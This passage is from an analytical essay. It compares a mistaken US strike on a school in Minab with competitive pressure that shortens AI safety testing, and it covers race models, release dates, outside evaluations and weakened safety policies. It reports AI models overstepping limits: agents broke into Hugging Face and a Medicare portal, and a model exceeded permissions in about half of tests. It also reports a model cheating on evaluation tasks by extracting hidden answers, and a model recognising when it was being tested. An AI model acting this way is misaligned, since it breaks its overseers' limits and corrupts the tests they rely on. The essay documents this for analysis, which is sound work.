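The best argument against waiting is that it might have lost the advantage of surprise. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and a delay might have let him and others go into hiding. But commanders could have kept the date and postponed only the strikes on fixed buildings with old data for a few days. The Guard's navy threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, so the base may have been an urgent target, though not necessarily every building on it. American forces hit the base again within about two hours, so they didn't need to destroy everything at once.

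### Hurry, old data and missing staff

The database entry had been wrong for about ten years, so the rush to start the war did not introduce the error. In July, a US official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Belgrade case was similar because the intelligence agencies had neglected their databases long before the campaign started.

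A database with thousands of entries will always contain some mistakes, so the rules call for a new check before an attack. A correct entry would have spared the school at any tempo, and a proper recheck would probably have spared it despite the bad entry. The old data and the override therefore both seem to have been necessary for the disaster, but only the override had much to do with the speed of the campaign.

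The evidence that speed was the motive comes from two anonymous people, who could be wrong about what the commanders were thinking. If officers had seen hundreds of similar alerts come to nothing over the years, they may have stopped regarding them as warnings. In that case, Vaughan's normalisation of deviance would explain the override better than hurry does, and the commanders might have ignored the alerts even with another month to prepare.

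Staff cuts are another possible cause. At Congress's direction, the Pentagon opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in late 2022. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth greatly reduced it after taking office in 2025. Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm, gave his name, unlike most of the people quoted about Minab. He told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists, which cover schools, hospitals and other protected places.

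Bryant said that everyone knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The problem therefore predated the cuts, which interrupted the work of correcting it. It is hard to say whether the office would have reached one school in Minab by February 2026 if it had kept its staff, but a former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

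The shortage of people who know how to prepare targets is much older. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### Were people or AI to blame?

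In the first weeks after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information, and that a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the mistake. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

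Later reporting is less favourable to the software. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but he does not explain what staff relied on the AI to do. Just Security raises the more specific possibility that Maven took in the old military label and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Investigators were reportedly examining this, but no public evidence confirms it.

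The CNN report partly supports Albergotti, since the software flagged the old data and people dismissed the alert. But it shifts much of the blame from the analysts to their commanders. It also weakens his argument that more AI would have prevented the strike, because commanders who were willing to bypass one automatic warning could have bypassed another. Still, a warning that the target looked like a school would have been much harder to ignore than a warning that an entry was old.

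AI could still have contributed indirectly, by letting planners prepare strikes so quickly that checking them became the slowest part of the work. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who compared casualty rates in Syria and Afghanistan, said that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

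This is plausible for the campaign as a whole, but harder to apply to the school. Staff had years to check a building that was already on a list. Maven contributed to the strike on the school only if the United States could not have attacked so many listed sites on the first day without the software, and nobody has shown that. Maven probably made more difference in the following weeks, when planners needed hundreds of targets a day and had already used many of their prepared ones.

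### The review that nobody ordered

After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the available intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. For Minab, analysts completed the first two stages within a week, and the results pointed to American responsibility. Three anonymous sources told Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

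One of them said the Pentagon was in "damage control". In 2025, a third-stage assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth later fired the director of the agency that produced it. Another US official, however, told CNN that the first results had made clear that the incident needed an investigation independent of Central Command and the agencies involved in the strike. The official said this investigation was supposed to replace the third stage. One of CNN's sources replied that the two could have run at the same time.

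A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version of the findings in April. On 19 May, Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), about two dozen Democratic senators demanded the full findings within a week. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon leaders intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had still released nothing. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

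The official who defended the delay said Central Command needed to look further into failures that went back many years. That could justify a late final report, but it is a poor reason to keep the early lessons from people who were still choosing targets. One of CNN's sources said the military "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Central Command shared what investigators learned from their interviews with only a handful of officers while the strikes went on. Unless Central Command quietly rechecked the other old entries in its data, commanders attacked roughly 12,000 more targets in the following month using data with the same faults.

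## Competitive pressure and the time AI developers give to safety testing

Competitive pressure from rivals pushes an AI developer to hurry, roughly as target demand pushes an air force. Commanders and politicians set the tempo of an air campaign, but nobody orders a developer to release a certain number of models a year. Competitive pressure is the expected loss of money, standing or influence from a rival releasing first, so it depends on how likely that is and how much the developer would lose.

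The deadline comes from competition among AI developers, who could all push it back if they trusted each other to do the same. To each company, though, it looks imposed from outside, like the deadline facing a crew that has found a rocket launcher about to fire.

### What a developer loses by waiting

A developer that delays a release for safety testing most obviously risks losing customers. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

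A company growing tenfold a year grows about 21 per cent a month. If an extra month of testing delayed all its growth by a month, the company would be 17 per cent smaller at any later date than it would have been without the delay. That is probably close to an upper limit, because the company can keep selling its existing models while it tests the new one. But Todd adds that revenue pays for computing power, so a company that loses sales also has less to spend on its next model.

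Investors and researchers may also prefer the company that seems to be winning, but haste can drive researchers away. Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders over safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

The leading developer also gains influence, which is harder to value in money. It can shape the industry's habits and what governments think is feasible. Staff at any developer can believe they are more careful than their rivals, and if they do, they may conclude that falling behind would itself be dangerous. Even a safety-minded company then has a reason to shorten its tests.

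### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

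A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. On the other hand, the team might have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

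se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise they settle at a lower level of safety, a Nash equilibrium in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Extra teams weaken the incentive for safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

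Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
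| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model. When every team knows the ranking, the leader only needs to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second-place team. If the lead is D, the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes every precaution when its lead is large enough, but drops nearly all of them when a rival is close behind.

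Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. If μ is 10, enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Real developers are somewhere between the last two columns, since they can try each other's public AI systems but not the unreleased ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy about unreleased systems lowers the risk if enmity is high. They point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust developers would need to agree on a slower race.

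### Two developers, two lengths of test

The race model has a single race with one winner, whereas developers release new AI models every few months and the runner-up stays in business. A hypothetical example with two developers is closer to an ordinary release decision. A and B each have a new AI model ready, and each can test it for ten weeks or for two. The market is worth 100 points. If they release together, they get 50 each. If one releases eight weeks before the other, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Lost customers, lawsuits and repairs caused by flaws in the released model cost its developer an average of 2 points after ten weeks of testing and 12 after two.

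| | B tests for ten weeks | B tests for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for ten weeks | A 48, B 48 | A 28, B 58 |
| A tests for two weeks | A 58, B 28 | A 38, B 38 |

If B runs the long test, A gets 48 points with the long test and 58 with the short one. If B runs the short test, A gets 28 with the long test and 38 with the short one. A does better with the short test in both cases, and so does B. They both choose it, so neither gets a head start, and each ends up with 38 points instead of 48.

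Both developers choose the short test because the head start gains them 20 points and the additional flaws lose them only 10. If customers and courts raised the penalty for flaws after a short test from 12 points to 27, the additional flaws would lose them 25 points, and both developers would choose the long test.

The result also changes if releasing first gains little but releasing second loses a lot. Suppose an early release gains 5 points and a late one loses 20, while flaws still subtract 2 points after a long test and 12 after a short one. A now prefers the long test if B chooses it (48 points against 43) and the short test if B hurries (38 against 28). The two could therefore settle into both running long tests or both running short ones. A believable promise from B might be enough to keep both testing for ten weeks, whereas in the first version each would have a reason to break such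 a promise.

None of these payoffs includes harm to the public. A short test could lead to a thousand points of damage to other people without changing what A and B prefer, unless someone penalizes them for it.

The race model omits other things as well. *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes one commenter's proposal to add a government regulator and a suggestion that developers need some kinds of safety for their systems to be useful in the real world. The second point has some force, since an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product. It applies less to dangers that customers don't notice, such as a model that would help a stranger make a weapon.

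The score c − s also assumes that every precaution costs speed. Better testing tools would weaken that link.

### Reports of shortened tests

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. Employees told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

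The following April, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting days, sometimes less than a week, to examine OpenAI's newest models. They had been given six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. One tester called the change "reckless" and thought the company should be becoming more cautious, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in testing the o3 model described less thorough work and too few resources, and that sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it was confident in its methods.

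Both reports rely heavily on anonymous insiders at a single company. GPT-4 is also an awkward baseline, because testers had to invent many of their methods while testing it, and repeating a test should take less time. But OpenAI had a large lead in early 2023 and much closer rivals two years later, so the race model would also predict the change.

### Releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each brought out a new top model about every ten weeks in 2026:

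| Developer | Model | Date | Days since its previous top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 61 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

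The first interval starts with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, a date given by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. The autumn dates for OpenAI come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

OpenAI also made smaller releases between the larger ones. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and published an update on both, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covered GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, OpenAI published a safety document every 19 days on average.

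The two companies also released their top models close together, two days apart in September and eight days apart in November. On 22 September, both released new models. This timing fits close rivalry, but with so few dates it could partly be coincidence.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published that day, describes the model as the company's first release since it called for "pacing the frontier". Calling for a slower race is compatible with releasing a model on the same day as a competitor. Developer A in the first example would do both, because it wants both companies to run long tests but loses 20 points if it runs one alone.

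### How long outsiders get

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports that it had ten business days of remote access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release (METR, 2026). It had the same access to Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks is about a fifth of the usual interval between top models. That period covers only METR's own tests, which mainly assessed whether the model could speed up AI research, not testing by the company or other outside groups. American targeting staff happen to allow intelligence agencies the same ten working days to answer a routine vetting request.

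Besides having limited time, METR relied primarily on what Anthropic told it about Mythos 5.1, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR's own supplementary tests could catch a surprising result, but it would have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had misread its own data.

METR tried to get a quick upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities by running a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tasks weren't difficult enough to find one. More time with the model would not have helped much unless METR had used the time to build harder tasks.

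METR recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the release. That left Anthropic plenty of time to respond, though METR's summary does not cover changes to the model after that date.

Politics can reduce outside testing too. The UK's AI Security Institute typically tests models before they reach the public. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If so, the institute lost its access because of a government request, not because the companies were in a hurry.

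Since then, METR's access has grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. METR had been working inside the company since August, studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

### Twice the progress in the same time

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen people.

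The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI assistance with the research.

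Readers can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but it is also a sign of how much the company worries about rivals. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and safety work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The check could have shown whether safety work was getting its share of the extra speed.

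If the estimate is right, a test of fixed length now delays more improvement than it used to. Suppose a full round of testing takes six weeks. At the doubled rate, a developer's next model improves as much in those six weeks as it used to in twelve, so customers who wait for the test to finish miss twice as much improvement. In the two-developer example, an eight-week head start might then be worth 40 points instead of 20, and the 25-point penalty would no longer be enough to make both developers run long tests.

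Long tests also overlap with the next release. The intervals between top models since April have averaged 72 days. At that rate, a developer running a six-month test like GPT-4's would have two newer models ready before the test ended.

A safety judgment can also go out of date quickly. On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR published its estimate six weeks later. The two don't strictly conflict, because METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI, but the margin was now very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much easier to see when the figures include models the company has not released. Staff may already be using those models while outsiders are still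 studying the previous release.

### Do automated tests make up for lost time?

The number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of how much testing was done, and OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times deserves to be taken seriously. Before the wider release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different topics. That much computing would take one chip about 80 years, or 3,000 chips about ten days. The company also used human experts and planned to continue the automated search after release.

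Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 through thousands of simulated scenarios, some modelled on real incidents. The testing was more than a formality, since the system card reports unflattering results. In one set of tests without the usual extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with.

Automated tests are less effective at finding problems that nobody has thought of. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI had the test running within two months of the break-in, which is impressive. But a fault that appears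 in nearly half of attempts doesn't take 700,000 hours to find, and OpenAI wrote the test only after GPT-5.6 Sol was already out.

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, as Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If a model behaves better under test than in use, running more tests makes the results more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most important for AI research are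 also becoming harder to measure.

Automation therefore helps most with questions that testers already know how to ask, and there it may more than make up for the lost months of testing. People still need time to read strange results, think of new questions and build harder tasks, and this work has probably suffered most.

### Do customers and courts punish haste?

Developers sometimes hold back a model when releasing it would do them enough harm. In late September 2026, OpenAI pulled the release of a new model amid widespread security worries, and GPT-6.1 was likely to be delayed (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). GPT-6.1 Terra came out about four weeks later, and GPT-6.2 three weeks after that. A delay of this length evidently didn't ruin the company. However, these worries were public, and a developer has much less reason to wait over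 a doubt that only its own testers know about.

Courts can punish developers more directly for rushing safety testing. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week so it could launch the model a day before a Google event. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

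If courts regularly made developers pay damages over short tests, flaws would cost developers more, which is the change that led A and B to choose the long test. But the parents filed their suit 15 months after the launch, and at the 2026 pace a developer would release about six more top models in that time.

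## Safety commitments that exist on paper

A safety framework is meant to protect testing from competitive pressure by having the developer decide what testing a model needs before it knows how close its rivals will be. Under that pressure, the developer can leave a rule in place and stop following it, as Talon Anvil reportedly did with the rules on offensive strikes. It can also rewrite the rule, which is easier for a company than for a commander because the company wrote its own rules.

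### What decoupling means

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's written rules and its daily practice. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic sociological explanation of why so many organisations have elaborate rules that don't match how their staff work.

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations need the approval of outsiders as well as good results. Governments, customers and the public expect a respectable hospital or company to have certain departments, procedures and experts. An organisation that adopts them gains trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not these improve its work. But following every rule strictly can be slow and expensive, and close inspection would produce a public record of failures. Organisations therefore keep the rules in place, leave the work to professionals and avoid measuring the results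 too carefully. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is hospitals that try to ignore information on how many patients they cure.

The people involved usually act in good faith. They assume their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

Meyer and Rowan expect more decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge the product, which describes AI safety fairly well. Customers discover within days whether a new model writes good code, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a test prevented. A developer that neglects safety may therefore hear no complaints for years.

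It is easy to confuse decoupling with other failures. Suppose a developer's framework promises six weeks of testing before every release:

| What happens | What to call it |
|---|---|
| For a year, staff test each model for two weeks, and everyone assumes that this is good enough | Decoupling |
| The chief executive knows that a model had two weeks of testing and tells the public it had six | Lying |
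| Before the next release, the company announces that better tools let it run the same tests in two weeks | Honest revision, if the tools are that good |
| Staff test for six weeks, but the tests can't detect the danger | A useless rule, faithfully followed |

Decoupling, a gap between what a company commits to and what it does, becomes lying once someone who knows about the gap denies it. A revision to a commitment looks suspicious if the company announces it only after breaking the old rule.

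### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. That version made no exception for what other companies did, but the April 2025 version added one. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements".

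OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The company described the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers. It presumably reasoned that a filter achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

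How much risk OpenAI would add by weakening its safeguards depends on whether the people it blocks switch to a rival's model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year ask OpenAI's model for help with a weapon and 100 ask a rival's. OpenAI blocks 95 per cent of them and the rival blocks 60 per cent. If nobody switches, 50 + 40 = 90 people get help. If OpenAI then lowered its figure to 65 per cent, it would still be stricter than the rival, but 350 + 40 = 390 people would get help. If instead everyone OpenAI blocked went to the rival and kept trying until they succeeded, 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 people would get help at either blocking rate. To judge the overall risk, OpenAI would need to know how many people switch, which is hard to find out.

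A commitment to stay stricter than the rival is also a weak limit. If several developers adopted the same clause, the least careful company would determine how far the others could lower their safeguards.

Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks (Fortune, 2025). The same update made it voluntary, instead of mandatory, to test whether a model could spread disinformation.

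The clause itself isn't decoupling, because OpenAI wrote the exception down before using it. The most useful part of the clause is probably the promise to announce any adjustment. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards quietly, it would break its own rule, and an outsider who noticed could cite the text.

### What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made a stronger promise. PC Gamer quotes it as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstrips its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required to keep risk acceptable. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or release models without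 adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the general commitment with narrower ones. These apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | Does Anthropic commit to delay? |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or loses its lead |
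| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No |
| The evidence is unclear | Not automatically; the company uses its judgment |

Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a careless competitor is close, which is when a pause would set it back the most. The leader in the race model behaves in much the same way, but Anthropic also lists safeguards that it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do. In April, it added to the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is true of any company and commits Anthropic to nothing.

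Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped thresholds would show the world when a danger had arrived, but they turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests didn't show the risk was high either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had done less than it expected. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards for future models alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest standard of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

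The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is reasonable, because easy definitions would have kept the promise to pause but made it useless, and fewer people would have noticed.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. He thinks a newspaper account that blamed competitive pressure was oversimplified but not wrong. One critic says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If outsiders relied on those assurances, announcing the change openly doesn't fully excuse it.

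The timing partly supports the critics. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached the next threshold for automating AI research. The old rules were therefore close to becoming stricter. However, crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, and Anthropic published such a report the same day, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

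In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its new security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The standard had first taken effect that same month, and the company called the revision minor.

The 2026 rewrite was a revision rather than decoupling, since Anthropic published both texts and explained the difference. But a company can close the gap between its rules and its practice by weakening the rules, which makes nobody safer. Meyer and Rowan predicted that an organisation will lose legitimacy if it openly admits its rules don't suit its work, and this is roughly what happened to Anthropic.

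### Late reports at Google and xAI

The main problem at Google and xAI was lateness. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, both companies voluntarily committed to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. About 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The experimental label matters more than the delay, because if a model that anyone can use counts as an experiment, a company can release first and report afterwards without changing its rules. Talon Anvil could similarly avoid a full review by calling a strike self-defence.

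xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revision in August. In July, it released Grok 4 without a system card, which it published about six weeks later.

A report published after a release is still useful to researchers and customers, and the tests it describes may have been finished beforehand. But it comes too late for outsiders to use it to object before the release.

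### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR saw both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which allows a closer comparison of public claims with internal evidence. The public version stated that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also disclosed that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products and internal systems, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported.

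*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

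A figure of 1.97 is 1.5 per cent below the line, and no existing measure of AI progress is nearly that precise. The public sentence may have been literally true, but it omitted the most important uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

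The company's position then changed over about three months:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report: research not yet faster by a factor of two |
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5: internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling |
| Early November | Filing for a sale of shares: the company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November | METR: models improving about twice as fast as before |
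| 10 November | Amended filing: the company has met the threshold |

Under the July version of Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the amended filing, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in its study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

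The earlier period that METR used for comparison included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic, so the increase may look larger than it would against the company's fastest earlier stretch.

What the company means by doubling matters too. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling the productivity of its researchers, and added that this didn't significantly change the policy. Cotra's calculation suggests that the two readings are far apart. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the required speed-up is the square of that figure:

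2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about ten, since easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. A company whose researchers are only twice as productive is therefore well short of the threshold as Anthropic defines it. The clarified definition may well be better, because it measures what the public should worry about, but it also makes the threshold much harder to reach.

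Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and announced the next day that the model had met the threshold. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy would not necessarily have required the company to wait. The policy calls for more security, monitoring and outside review when a model reaches the threshold, but the commitment to delay depends on rivals, and OpenAI was close enough to release its own top model eight days later.

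The difference between the private and public wording seems to come from the ordinary temptation to round a number in one's own favour, which is strongest when the number is close to a limit. It doesn't look like decoupling, because it lasted about three months and Anthropic itself gave METR the private text.

A different disclosure in the August report fits the definition better. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary on the report, describes a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Classifiers are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic had presented them as a main protection against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk as a result, though not above "low".

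Meyer and Rowan would expect an organisation to avoid looking for such a gap, yet Anthropic found this one and published it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical about these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming information that it didn't have to.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

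In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to share what it learns so that society can make well-informed choices about new risks. Whether the company broke that promise depends on when its staff understood what the agent had done. If they knew in June, they withheld the information for about three months from the people who most needed it. If they found out only in September, the failure was in monitoring, and even a sincere promise to share was of little use because nobody had the information.

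### What audits can measure

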